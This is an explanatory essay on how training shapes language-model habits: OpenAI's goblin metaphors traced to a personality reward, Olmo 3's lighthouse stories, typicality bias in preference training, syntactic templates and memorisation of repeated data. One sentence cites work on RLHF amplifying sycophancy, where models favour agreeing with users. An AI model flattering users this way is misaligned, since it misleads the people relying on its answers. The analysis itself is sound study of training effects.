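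Hamilton and Mimno also conjecture about why the lighthouse stories had so much influence. Many of the other post-training stories use copyrighted characters, crude humor or adult content, which developers usually train models to avoid. If training steers a model away from those stories, it is left with the harmless, generic ones to imitate. They leave this to future work. The conjecture would explain a preference for gentle, old-fashioned tales, but not why they feature lighthouses rather than something equally safe, such as windmills. One test would be to label the training stories as safe or unsafe and see whether lighthouses are common among the safe ones.

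### The goblins in ChatGPT

Searching training text can miss a habit that came from a reward, because a reward is a score rather than a passage of text. The best-documented example is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models began comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

Users had also noticed the metaphors and reported examples including the phrase "sensible little goblin" and the claim that ovens are "filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

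The investigation began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't state the starting rates for these relative increases, and it says that the level did not look alarming at the time.

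The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, released a few months later, and staff found a pattern in it. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, one of which, "Nerdy", added a system prompt describing a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension through language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By these figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as responses without that personality.

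This concentration alone doesn't show that training was responsible. A prompt that asks for playful language will get more playful words from any model, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more about fantasy games. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explained part of the effect. It suspected training because mentions of goblins had increased from one model release to the next.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during RL, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. If the words had made no difference, the figure would probably have been near 50%.

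This is the strongest evidence in the account because it identifies a particular reward and shows the direction of its bias. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, so the reward could have favored the general tone rather than the word. Comparing the reward's scores for answers that are identical except that another image replaces the goblin would separate the two explanations, much as experiments that insert a chosen metaphor into training data do. The distinction may not matter much for the history of the habit, since RL would make goblins more common in either case.

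OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal and doesn't say who or what produced the scores.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To see whether the habit had spread, OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions doubled in Nerdy answers, for example, they also roughly doubled in ordinary answers, though from a much lower level.

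OpenAI measured the two rates rising together, but the explanation that Nerdy training caused both increases is an inference. Another reward that favored whimsical language under every prompt would also have made both rates rise. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would show whether that reward was responsible, but OpenAI reports no such run. OpenAI is suitably cautious, writing that the evidence "suggests" that the habit transferred.

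OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. RL rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, and the model starts to mention goblins more often. Developers then put some of the model's answers into the SFT data for later training, which strengthens the habit. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

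The search shows that the words were in the data, but not how much they contributed, because OpenAI gives no count and didn't train a version of GPT-5.5 without them. Some indirect evidence suggests that they did contribute. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Goblins then appeared more often in GPT-5.5's responses than in GPT-5.4's, even when OpenAI left the Nerdy responses out of the comparison. GPT-5.5 never had that personality in ChatGPT, so by then the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

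GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction in Codex. As quoted by Mother Jones, it forbids talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. If goblins disappeared from models trained after these changes, that would support OpenAI's general diagnosis, but it wouldn't show whether the reward or the SFT examples mattered more, because the company changed both.

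The explanation of the cause comes only from OpenAI. Outsiders can confirm that the models talked about goblins and that the instruction existed, but they can't check the cause because the rewards, training outputs and SFT data are private. OpenAI also chose which figures to publish. Its causal account is more complete than Hamilton and Mimno's because the company had records that they lacked for three of their four models.

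### Can a habit stay with one prompt?

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, outside researchers Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a habit that a model learns under one system prompt will appear under others. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always contained the word "goblin". They trained each version under a single system prompt, then counted uses of the word under that prompt and many others.

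After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers with that prompt and in 50.5% with other prompts. For Qwen the figures were 56.0% and 39.4%. When the training prompt called for a playful mentor instead, goblins appeared mostly in answers with that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than with other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the general assistant that a model presents unless asked to be something else. In their account, training under a generic prompt changes this persona and so affects all of the model's behavior, while training under an unusual prompt mainly changes the behavior tied to that prompt. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their state under its default prompt. Habits stayed narrower when the prompt moved the activations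 farther, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama across goblins and three other behaviors.

OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor, yet its goblins did spread. This may count against OpenAI's explanation, but the comparison is limited because Zhao and colleagues used SFT to teach small models to mention goblins, whereas OpenAI's habit began during RL in much larger models. An earlier round of training can also change the result. When the models first learned to mention goblins under their default prompt, the average gap for three other prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This is partly to be expected, since the first round had already taught the habit everywhere. In a less direct intervention, a model was taught before any goblin training to answer ordinary web text in its default manner while the playful prompt was present, and the gap fell only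 from 61.9 points to 51.3.

The feedback loop is one way to reconcile the results. If OpenAI reused goblin-filled answers as SFT examples with ordinary prompts, the model would have learned the habit under those prompts directly. OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied the reused answers. It also saw the two rates rise together during RL, so reusing answers may not be the whole explanation.

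Developers have not explained most habits of their commercial models. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed official documents, research and user discussions about eight developers' models up to October 1, 2026. They found few comparable measurements for the newest releases and warn that public reports can't isolate the training mechanism behind a habit. For example, some users of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash blamed its odd wording on distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, but they had no evidence from its training. Even older, better-studied habits, such as the overuse of "delve" in scientific writing, lack a settled explanation.

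Wu and colleagues also point out that a high count isn't enough to identify a tic. They recommend also counting the cases where a reader judges the phrase unnecessary. OpenAI followed the same principle with "frog", since a model that answers many questions about frogs has to use the word.

### Grammatical patterns

Researchers can also search training data for grammatical patterns, even when the words that fill them are new. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for sequences that kept recurring. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the same pattern:

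determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun

Shaib and colleagues call such a recurring sequence a syntactic template. They considered sequences of four to eight words and kept the 100 most frequent in each collection.

When nine models summarized movie reviews, about 95% of their summaries contained at least one template of six words, compared with 46% of summaries written by people. Changing the temperature or top-p setting barely changed the rate for OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3.

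Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues also divided the number of templates by the number of words. In movie reviews, OLMo-7B and GPT-4o used about as many templates per word as people did (0.041 compared with 0.040), but Llama-3-70B used 0.151. In news summaries, all nine models used more templates per word than people. In summaries of medical evidence, which follow a fixed form, seven of the nine used fewer. Grammatical repetition depends heavily on genre, and some of the gap between models and people in the simpler count comes from text length.

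To find where the templates came from, Shaib and colleagues randomly sampled 10 billion tokens from OLMo-7B's pretraining data and listed the sample's 50,000 most common six-word patterns. About 75% of the model's templates were on the list. Including the fine-tuning data raised the figure to 76%.

In the paper's detailed results, templates from human writing matched at almost the same rate as the model's: 73% in the pretraining data, and 78% with the fine-tuning data included. The abstract contrasts the model's 76% with 35% for human-written text, which would suggest that models rely on stock patterns from their training data far more than people do. But the detailed results give 35% as the rate for randomly chosen sequences that are not templates.

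The corrected comparison makes the finding less surprising. Patterns that recur in one collection of English tend to be common in English generally, so a large sample of web text will contain most of them, whoever wrote the collection. A match shows that the model could have learned the pattern from its data, but it doesn't explain why the model uses the pattern more often than people do. A match also doesn't show which training stage the pattern came from, because the fine-tuning data alone contained 73% of the model's templates.

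Saved copies of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining give better evidence about timing. Shaib and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. At the first saved copy, after 4 billion tokens, perplexity was about 200 for text that matched a template and about 500 for other sequences. So the model had learned these patterns very early, long before anyone trained it as an assistant, though later stages could still have changed how often it used them.

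Shaib and colleagues also used parts of speech to look for loose copying. They gave OLMo-7B the opening of passages that occur thousands of times in its pretraining data and compared its continuations with the originals. Exact copies made up 5.3% of the continuations. Counting every continuation with the same sequence of parts of speech as the original raised the figure to 6.4%. In the extra cases, the model typically kept the sentence structure but changed a number or swapped "proprietor" and "owner".

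### Phrases that already exist online

OLMo-7B copied in that experiment because its prompts were the openings of heavily repeated passages. Ordinary requests are a better guide to a model's default style. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of models' output matches text on the web when nobody is trying to make them copy.

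Aerni and colleagues sent 3,696 requests for stories, essays, reviews, tutorials and other texts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Because the developers keep their training data private, the researchers searched 10 terabytes of public web text instead. They counted every character in the models' responses that belonged to an exact match of at least 50 characters, about the length of a short sentence, and excluded anything the model could have copied from the request.

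On average, between 7% and 15% of each model's text consisted of such matches. Explanatory writing had at least three times the rate of creative writing, and encyclopedia articles had the highest rate, at over 27%. Only about 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters or more, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Temperature had almost no effect.

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues collected stories, movie reviews and explanations that people posted after the models' training ended. The median human text contained no match. The average was high in one category, movie reviews, where more than 7% of the text matched. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 reviews with the most overlap and found that at least 122 of them copied an older review.

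A match doesn't prove that a model memorized a particular page. Some matching strings are distinctive and appear on only a few pages, but others are stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", that two people could easily write independently. The web collection also ends in March 2022, and models trained on later or private text may have copied passages it doesn't contain.

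Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles about events from before and after the end of their training, a comparison that helps separate memory from common phrasing. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Both sets of articles would contain the usual phrases of journalism, so the difference probably comes from reports in the training data. The overlap in articles about later events shows how much text can match when there is no report of the event to copy.

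Stories had much less overlap. When the models answered prompts from the Reddit writing forum, half of their stories contained no match of 50 characters. The lighthouse stories repeat story elements more than sentences, so a search for copied text would miss most of what makes them alike.

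## Theory: how a preference for familiar text magnifies a small lead

Frequency matching may not be enough to explain why Elias and lighthouses appear so much more often in Olmo 3's writing than in its post-training stories. Preference training could also produce such habits.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit account of that route. Zhang and colleagues argue that judges tend to prefer familiar text when quality is equal, which they call typicality bias. The idea comes from findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. They then show how preference training could turn a mild typicality bias into mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few of the many acceptable answers.

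### The reward and the penalty

In the standard form of preference training, developers first fit a reward function to judges' comparisons, so that answers the judges preferred get higher scores. Zhang and colleagues assume that this reward has the form

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete answer, and r_true(x, y) is the answer's real quality. The probability of that answer under the reference model, which is the model before preference training, is π_ref(y | x). The logarithm of this probability is a measure of familiarity, since a model trained on vast amounts of text gives higher probabilities to conventional writing. The number α is the strength of the typicality bias, and the noise term ε(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

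Training then looks for a new model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the average reward of the new model's answers. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The positive number β sets the penalty's strength.

To find the best π for a given prompt, define another distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

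where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

The last step is to put the assumed reward into π*. Because exp(α · log π_ref / β) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, the familiarity term combines with the π_ref already in the formula. The noise term cancels, which leaves

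π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1, and only differences in quality change the reference model's proportions. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that DPO, which skips the separate reward function, fits a model of the same general form, so the result also applies to DPO.

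### Nineteen names

If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels. Their relative probabilities then depend only on π_ref raised to the power γ. An answer twice as likely as another under π_ref becomes 2^γ times as likely.

Suppose a reference model chooses among 19 equally suitable names for a lighthouse keeper, giving one name a probability of 10% and each of the other 18 a probability of 5%. The table shows the effect of increasing γ. The last column is 1 divided by the probability that two independent draws give the same name, a measure from Skobelev and colleagues. It can be read as the number of equally likely names that would produce the same amount of repetition.

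| γ | Leading name | Each other name | Effective number of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 18.2 |
| 3 | 31% | 3.8% | 8.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 2.0% | 2.4 |
| 9 | 97% | 0.2% | 1.1 |

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3. Halving β to 0.05 raises γ to 5, so a developer who weakens the penalty also strengthens the effect of the bias, even though the judges haven't changed.

The leading name can be rare, as long as it is more likely than each of the alternatives. If it starts at 1% and 198 other names have 0.5% each, it reaches 72% at γ = 9. A feature that is rare in training could dominate a model's output in this way.

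Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars and got the same one every time, about a car that gets a flat tire from a fork in the road. This looks like an extreme case. The joke may have been only slightly more likely than other car jokes before preference training, though the example doesn't include the earlier probabilities.

For a choice of one token, raising the probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. At γ = 5, the model behaves as if its temperature were 0.2, but the effect is built into its parameters. A user could in principle restore the names' original proportions by sampling at a temperature of 5, but this would make the rest of the story worse.

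An answer that starts with half the leader's probability still overtakes it if its true reward is higher by more than (α + β) · log 2, which is about 0.21 when α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The theory therefore predicts the most concentration where many answers are about equally good, such as for stories and jokes, and less where one answer is clearly right.

### Repeated rounds

Developers may run preference training more than once. Call the original model π₀, and suppose that the first round, with answers of equal quality, produces π₁ ∝ π₀^γ. If the second round uses π₁ both as its reference and as its measure of familiarity, it produces

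π₂ ∝ π₁^γ ∝ π₀^(γ·γ)

The exponents multiply. Two rounds at γ = 3 have the same effect as one round at γ = 9.

This result depends on what the judges find familiar changing along with the model. If the second round starts from π₁ but what the judges find familiar is still what was likely under π₀, the reward contributes only another factor of π₀^(α/β), and the exponent becomes 1 + 2α/β. The table compares the two cases for the leading name, with α/β = 2.

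| Rounds | Familiarity measured by the latest model | Familiarity measured by the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ = 3, 31% | γ = 3, 31% |
| 2 | γ = 9, 97% | γ = 5, 64% |
| 3 | γ = 27, over 99.9% | γ = 7, 88% |

Human judges are probably closer to the right-hand column, since one round of training doesn't change what they have read. The left-hand column would fit a judge built from the latest version of the model. If every round uses π₀ both as its reference and as its measure of familiarity, the exponent stays at 3 however many rounds there are.

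SFT has no such exponent in its optimum, so a perfect learner would keep the leading name at 10% if the examples did. For an imperfect one, Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the distribution of the examples, q is the model's, and C is the probability that two independent draws coincide. In the example with 19 names, C is 0.055 at the start and 0.417 at γ = 5. A fine-tuned model could become that concentrated only if its average loss were at least 0.13 above the minimum.

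More examples can reduce that kind of error, but more comparisons from the same judges wouldn't remove typicality bias, because they would better estimate a reward that already contains it.

### Do judges prefer familiar text?

The derivation assumes that α is positive, so the theory needs evidence that it is. Zhang and colleagues looked for this evidence in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability was also the one people rated more helpful.

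Their regression was

P(i rated above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)))

where ℓᵢ is the average log-probability per token of answer i under the base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5. Both have a standard error of about 0.07, which gives approximate 95% intervals of 0.43 to 0.71 and 0.51 to 0.79. For Llama, an answer's chance of winning rose by 17 percentage points, from about 41% to 59%, as the difference in familiarity went from one standard deviation below zero to one above.

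When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence that raters' choices correlate with probability under a base model, but weaker evidence that raters are biased toward familiar text, because correctness is only one part of quality. The clearer of two correct answers may be both more probable and more helpful, so a rater could prefer it for its clarity rather than its familiarity. Correctness also means little for stories, where the theory should matter most.

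The regression and the derivation also use different units. The regression uses the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 in the regression corresponds to only 0.0057 in the derivation. If β is 0.1, using 0.57 directly gives γ = 6.7 and raises the leading name from 10% to about 85%, while the converted value gives γ = 1.06 and leaves it near 10%. The estimate therefore supports the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to cause mode collapse in long answers.

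Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human judges. But these pairs weren't matched for correctness, so better answers may simply have been more probable. The association was generally stronger with larger base models, which could mean that their probabilities are a better measure of familiarity or of quality.

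### Why "delve"?

Researchers also came to study judges' tastes by investigating the overuse of "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words whose use had risen sharply between 2020 and 2024 with no obvious explanation in science or world events. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones and kept only the words from this list that it used more than the human authors had. This left 21 words, including "delves", which had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in PubMed.

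Juzek and Ward next considered why a model would overuse these words. ChatGPT's training data is private, so they checked scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia instead, and found the words far less often there than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from the English of Nigerian workers who rated answers, so Juzek and Ward also checked samples of different varieties of English. The samples did not support this idea, but most contained only about a million words. In PubMed, "delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in 2020, so samples that small could easily miss a real difference.

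To examine the model's design, they compared two versions of Llama 2 with the same architecture, one before and one after training as an assistant. They measured the model's uncertainty at each word, which they interpret as surprise. The base version scored almost the same on human abstracts (1.616) as on ChatGPT's (1.633), while the assistant version scored 1.051 on human abstracts and 0.886 on ChatGPT's. Because the architecture was the same, the larger gap in the assistant version suggests an effect of post-training. It doesn't show that the overused words caused the gap, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways.

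Juzek and Ward found no evidence that architecture or training data caused the overuse, although they still suspected that both played some part. They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, and found no significant preference overall. People did prefer the abstract without these words when the other one used "delve" in its first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots. The pairs weren't ideal, since ChatGPT had been told to use particular words whether or not they suited the abstract.

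### A taste for certain words

The follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), used a better comparison. Juzek and Ward gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B and had each model continue them. The Instruct version had received preference training with DPO.

"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base's text to 51.4 in Instruct's, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The exact ratio for "nuanced" is unreliable because Base used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. But Instruct used it more than 100 times, so the increase itself isn't in doubt. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base did, 813 were also more common in Instruct's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

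Instruct had also been through SFT and safety training. Juzek and Ward say that neither is known to cause word overuse, but this assumption now looks doubtful, given how often the name Elara appears in Olmo 3's fine-tuning stories. Comparing Base with Instruct shows the combined effect of all these stages.

They therefore tested people's preferences again. This time they had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, without telling it which words to use. They removed every version that contained any of the best-known chatbot words, such as "delve", and scored the rest by how many of Instruct's favored words they used. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length.

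Researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters there. After removing careless or very fast responses, they had 4,039 ratings. People chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

This was significant in a simple test (p < 0.01), but that test treats every rating as independent, although the same people rated many pairs and the same 30 pairs appeared throughout. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that accounts for these repeated ratings and reported a highly significant result. However, that result compares the average preference with zero, when no preference would be 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes 50%.

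The result for the most overused word, "nuanced", was also the opposite of what was expected. When the high-scoring version contained it, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward, who hadn't planned this comparison, suggest that people may have seen "nuanced", like "delve", as a sign of chatbot writing. If so, raters who worked before the word became known for this might have judged it differently.

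If the 52.4% preference is real, the optimum derived above shows how it could produce a visible habit despite being too weak to notice in any single comparison. A preference of that size corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1, which would multiply the ratio of the high-scoring version to the other one by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 25 at β = 0.03.

### Familiarity is only one possible bias

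The "delve" studies support the idea that judges' tastes can shape a model's vocabulary, but they don't support typicality bias in particular. Juzek and Ward sorted the abstracts by the words they contained, not by their probability under a base model. "Nuanced" was also very rare in Base's text. If Base usually used another adjective, a bias toward familiar text would have made "nuanced" even rarer.

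If judges directly favor a feature, adding a bonus δ to the reward of every answer that has it, the optimum multiplies the feature's odds by exp(δ/β), however rare it was. With δ/β = 5, a feature in 1% of answers rises to 60%. Typicality bias instead makes the rarer of two equally good answers even rarer. If the reference model gives them probabilities of 1% and 99%, the rarer one falls to about one in a million at γ = 3. A reward that directly favors a word, as OpenAI's did with "goblin", can make the word common even if it was rare at first.

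Researchers have found other biases of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) cites earlier work in which an answer's length correlated with judges' preferences, and argues that standard training can magnify such patterns. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar result, that the learned reward will favor agreement if raters favor answers that affirm the user's opinion. Some of these biases may operate alongside typicality bias, and counting what the model outputs can't separate their effects.

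### Why Elias and not a more common name?

Typicality bias can only magnify a lead that already exists in the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gave every name the same probability, raising those probabilities to any power would leave them equal. But if its probabilities matched how often each name appears in fiction, sharpening would favor the most common names.

Hamilton and Mimno's counts show that sharpening can't have worked directly from the name frequencies in the pretraining fiction. Of the three core names, "Mara" is the most common in the web fiction from Olmo 3's pretraining data, so sharpening would have kept it ahead, but Olmo's stories use "Elara" 78 times as often. Traditional names such as John are presumably much more common in fiction than any of the three, so sharpening would have favored them instead.

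The theory fits better if the lead appeared during SFT, before any judge compared answers. Elara, Elias and Mara already rank in the same order in Olmo 3's post-training stories as in its output. Raising the ratio of Elara to Elias in the training stories to a power of about 2.8 would give their ratio in the output. For Elias and Mara, the exponent would be about 2.7.

The close agreement may be a coincidence, because it is based on only three names and doesn't hold for the professions. The counts also include every repetition of a name within a story, and the training stories come from all the post-training stages.

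Even if the exponent is real, it doesn't explain how Elara gained a lead in the older models that Olmo probably got the name from. Zhang and colleagues' appendix includes three sample stories that begin with the question "Are there children?", with characters that include Mara, Elara and Elias. If typicality bias produced those names too, each must already have had a lead in an earlier model.

Researchers could test this on Olmo 3 because its intermediate versions are public. They could give the same unfinished stories to the versions from just before and just after preference training, and record the probability of each name at the point where the story introduces its hero. If typicality bias is the main cause, then for names that suit the story equally well, the later probabilities should be roughly proportional to the earlier ones raised to a single power. If an unlikely name overtakes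 a likelier one, the judges or the training pairs must have favored it for some other reason.

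## Experiments on repeated training examples

Repeating a training example can give it the early lead that typicality bias could then magnify. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 different stories, and the only one about a lighthouse makes up 0.01% of the examples. If that story appears 100 times alongside the 9,999 others, it makes up 100 of 10,099 examples, or about 1%. A learner that matched frequencies perfectly would write it about 100 times as often as one trained without the repeats.

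Real models don't respond in proportion to how often an example is repeated. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who worried that models would leak private or copyrighted text, so they looked for copied passages rather than habits of style.

### From copies to copying

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in two collections of web text. They had models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters generate text without a prompt, and checked how often the same sequences appeared. A sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a sequence with one copy, whereas a model that matched the training distribution perfectly would have produced it 10 times as often.

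The absolute rates are evidence against this effect turning a rare lighthouse into a default, although it looks like the kind of amplification that could. In an amount of output equal to the training data, the models produced repeated sequences fewer times than the data contains them, and they almost never produced a sequence with a single copy. For example, if a sequence with 10 copies turned up once in that much output, a sequence with one copy would turn up 0.001 times on average. Lighthouses, in contrast, are far more common in Olmo's stories than in the stories it trained on.

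Kandpal and colleagues leave explaining the steep curve to future research. Sequence length may partly explain it, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If repetition raises the probability of each token in a 25-token passage from 50% to 66%, the whole passage becomes about 1,000 times as likely. The same increase would make a one-token name only 1.3 times as likely. The figure of 1,000 therefore doesn't apply to names and settings.

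Extra passes over the whole training set also increased copying. Doubling the number of passes made the smallest model generate training sequences about three times as often, regardless of how many copies of each sequence were in the training set. A perfect learner would show no change, because extra passes don't change the proportion of the data that each sequence makes up.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested whether GPT-Neo models could finish passages from their training data when given the exact opening. A passage counted as extractable if the model, always choosing the most likely token, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. For passages with between 2 and 900 copies in the training data, each doubling of copies added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share that was extractable. Each tenfold increase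 in model size added 19 points.

A model can easily guess some passages, such as number sequences, without having seen them. To account for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages when given a 50-token opening and 65% when given a 450-token opening. A request such as "Write a story" supplies no such opening, so these percentages are weak evidence of what a model writes by default.

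### Removing the copies

If duplicates cause copying, removing them should reduce it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) tested this on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. C4's makers had already removed some duplicates, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times in the training portion.

Lee and colleagues used two methods to remove repeated text. Exact matching deletes any run of at least 50 tokens that also occurs in another document. Approximate matching finds documents that share many five-token sequences, then removes those that differ in less than about a fifth of their tokens. Approximate matching identified 3% of the documents in C4 and 13.6% of those in a collection of news articles as near-copies.

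They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and the cleaned collections. After one pass, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original data were in copied runs of 50 tokens or more. Removing duplicates by approximate matching reduced this share to 0.19%, and exact matching reduced it to 0.14%. The models trained on cleaned data also predicted other text at least as well as the original model. When Kandpal and colleagues later tested two models from this study with longer sequences, the one trained on data cleaned by exact matching copied about one-twentieth as much as the other.

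Lee and colleagues also say that duplicates bias a model toward particular kinds of examples and can make its output less varied. This is plausible, but they measured copied text, not variety.

Many of the near-copies in C4 were pages that software had filled in from a template. Two flight advertisements, for instance, differ only in the places, the dates and the number of flights a week. Such pages are closer to a stylistic default than exact copies are, because the same template recurs with different details. Approximate matching can catch these pages, but neither it nor exact matching would remove a thousand differently worded stories about a lighthouse keeper.

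### How many copies it takes

Passages that are repeated on the web may be unusual in other ways. Legal notices and advertisements, for instance, may be easier to predict than other text. To avoid this problem, later researchers chose which passages to repeat and how many copies to include.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. Educational web pages made up 98% of the data, and the rest came from public-domain books in Project Gutenberg. The book data included groups of 500 randomly chosen excerpts, each about 8,000 tokens long. They repeated the excerpts in each group a different number of times, from 1 to 128.

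Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, no model reproduced the next 50 exactly if the excerpt had appeared fewer than eight times in training. The 8-billion-parameter model did so for two of the excerpts that appeared eight times. Among the excerpts that appeared 128 times, it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens for 248, or about half. The 3-billion-parameter model did this for three excerpts and the smallest model for none.

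Xu and colleagues also measured partial overlap with Rouge-L, the length of the longest series of words that two texts contain in the same order, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated passages from the books score about 0.18. The table gives the scores for 500-token continuations of 500-token openings.

| Appearances in training | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
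| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 |

The score hardly changed when an excerpt appeared eight times in the training data, but with 64 appearances the larger model came close to copying it in full. These scores are the best case for copying because the prompt began at the very start of the excerpt. When Xu and colleagues started the prompt even slightly further in, the models copied much less.

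Copying also rose abruptly with repetition during fine-tuning. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024) fine-tuned two small GPT-Neo models for a single pass over a training set. About 500,000 documents appeared in it once, 280 appeared twice, another 280 three times, and so on up to 30 times. The 125-million-parameter model reproduced 10% of the documents with 15 copies, 69% of those with 20 and 97% of those with 25. The 350-million-parameter model reached 10% at only 10 copies.

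These thresholds depend on the model, the training and the test, so there is no general number of repetitions at which models start copying. In both experiments, though, a few extra repetitions had almost no effect at one point and a very large effect at another.

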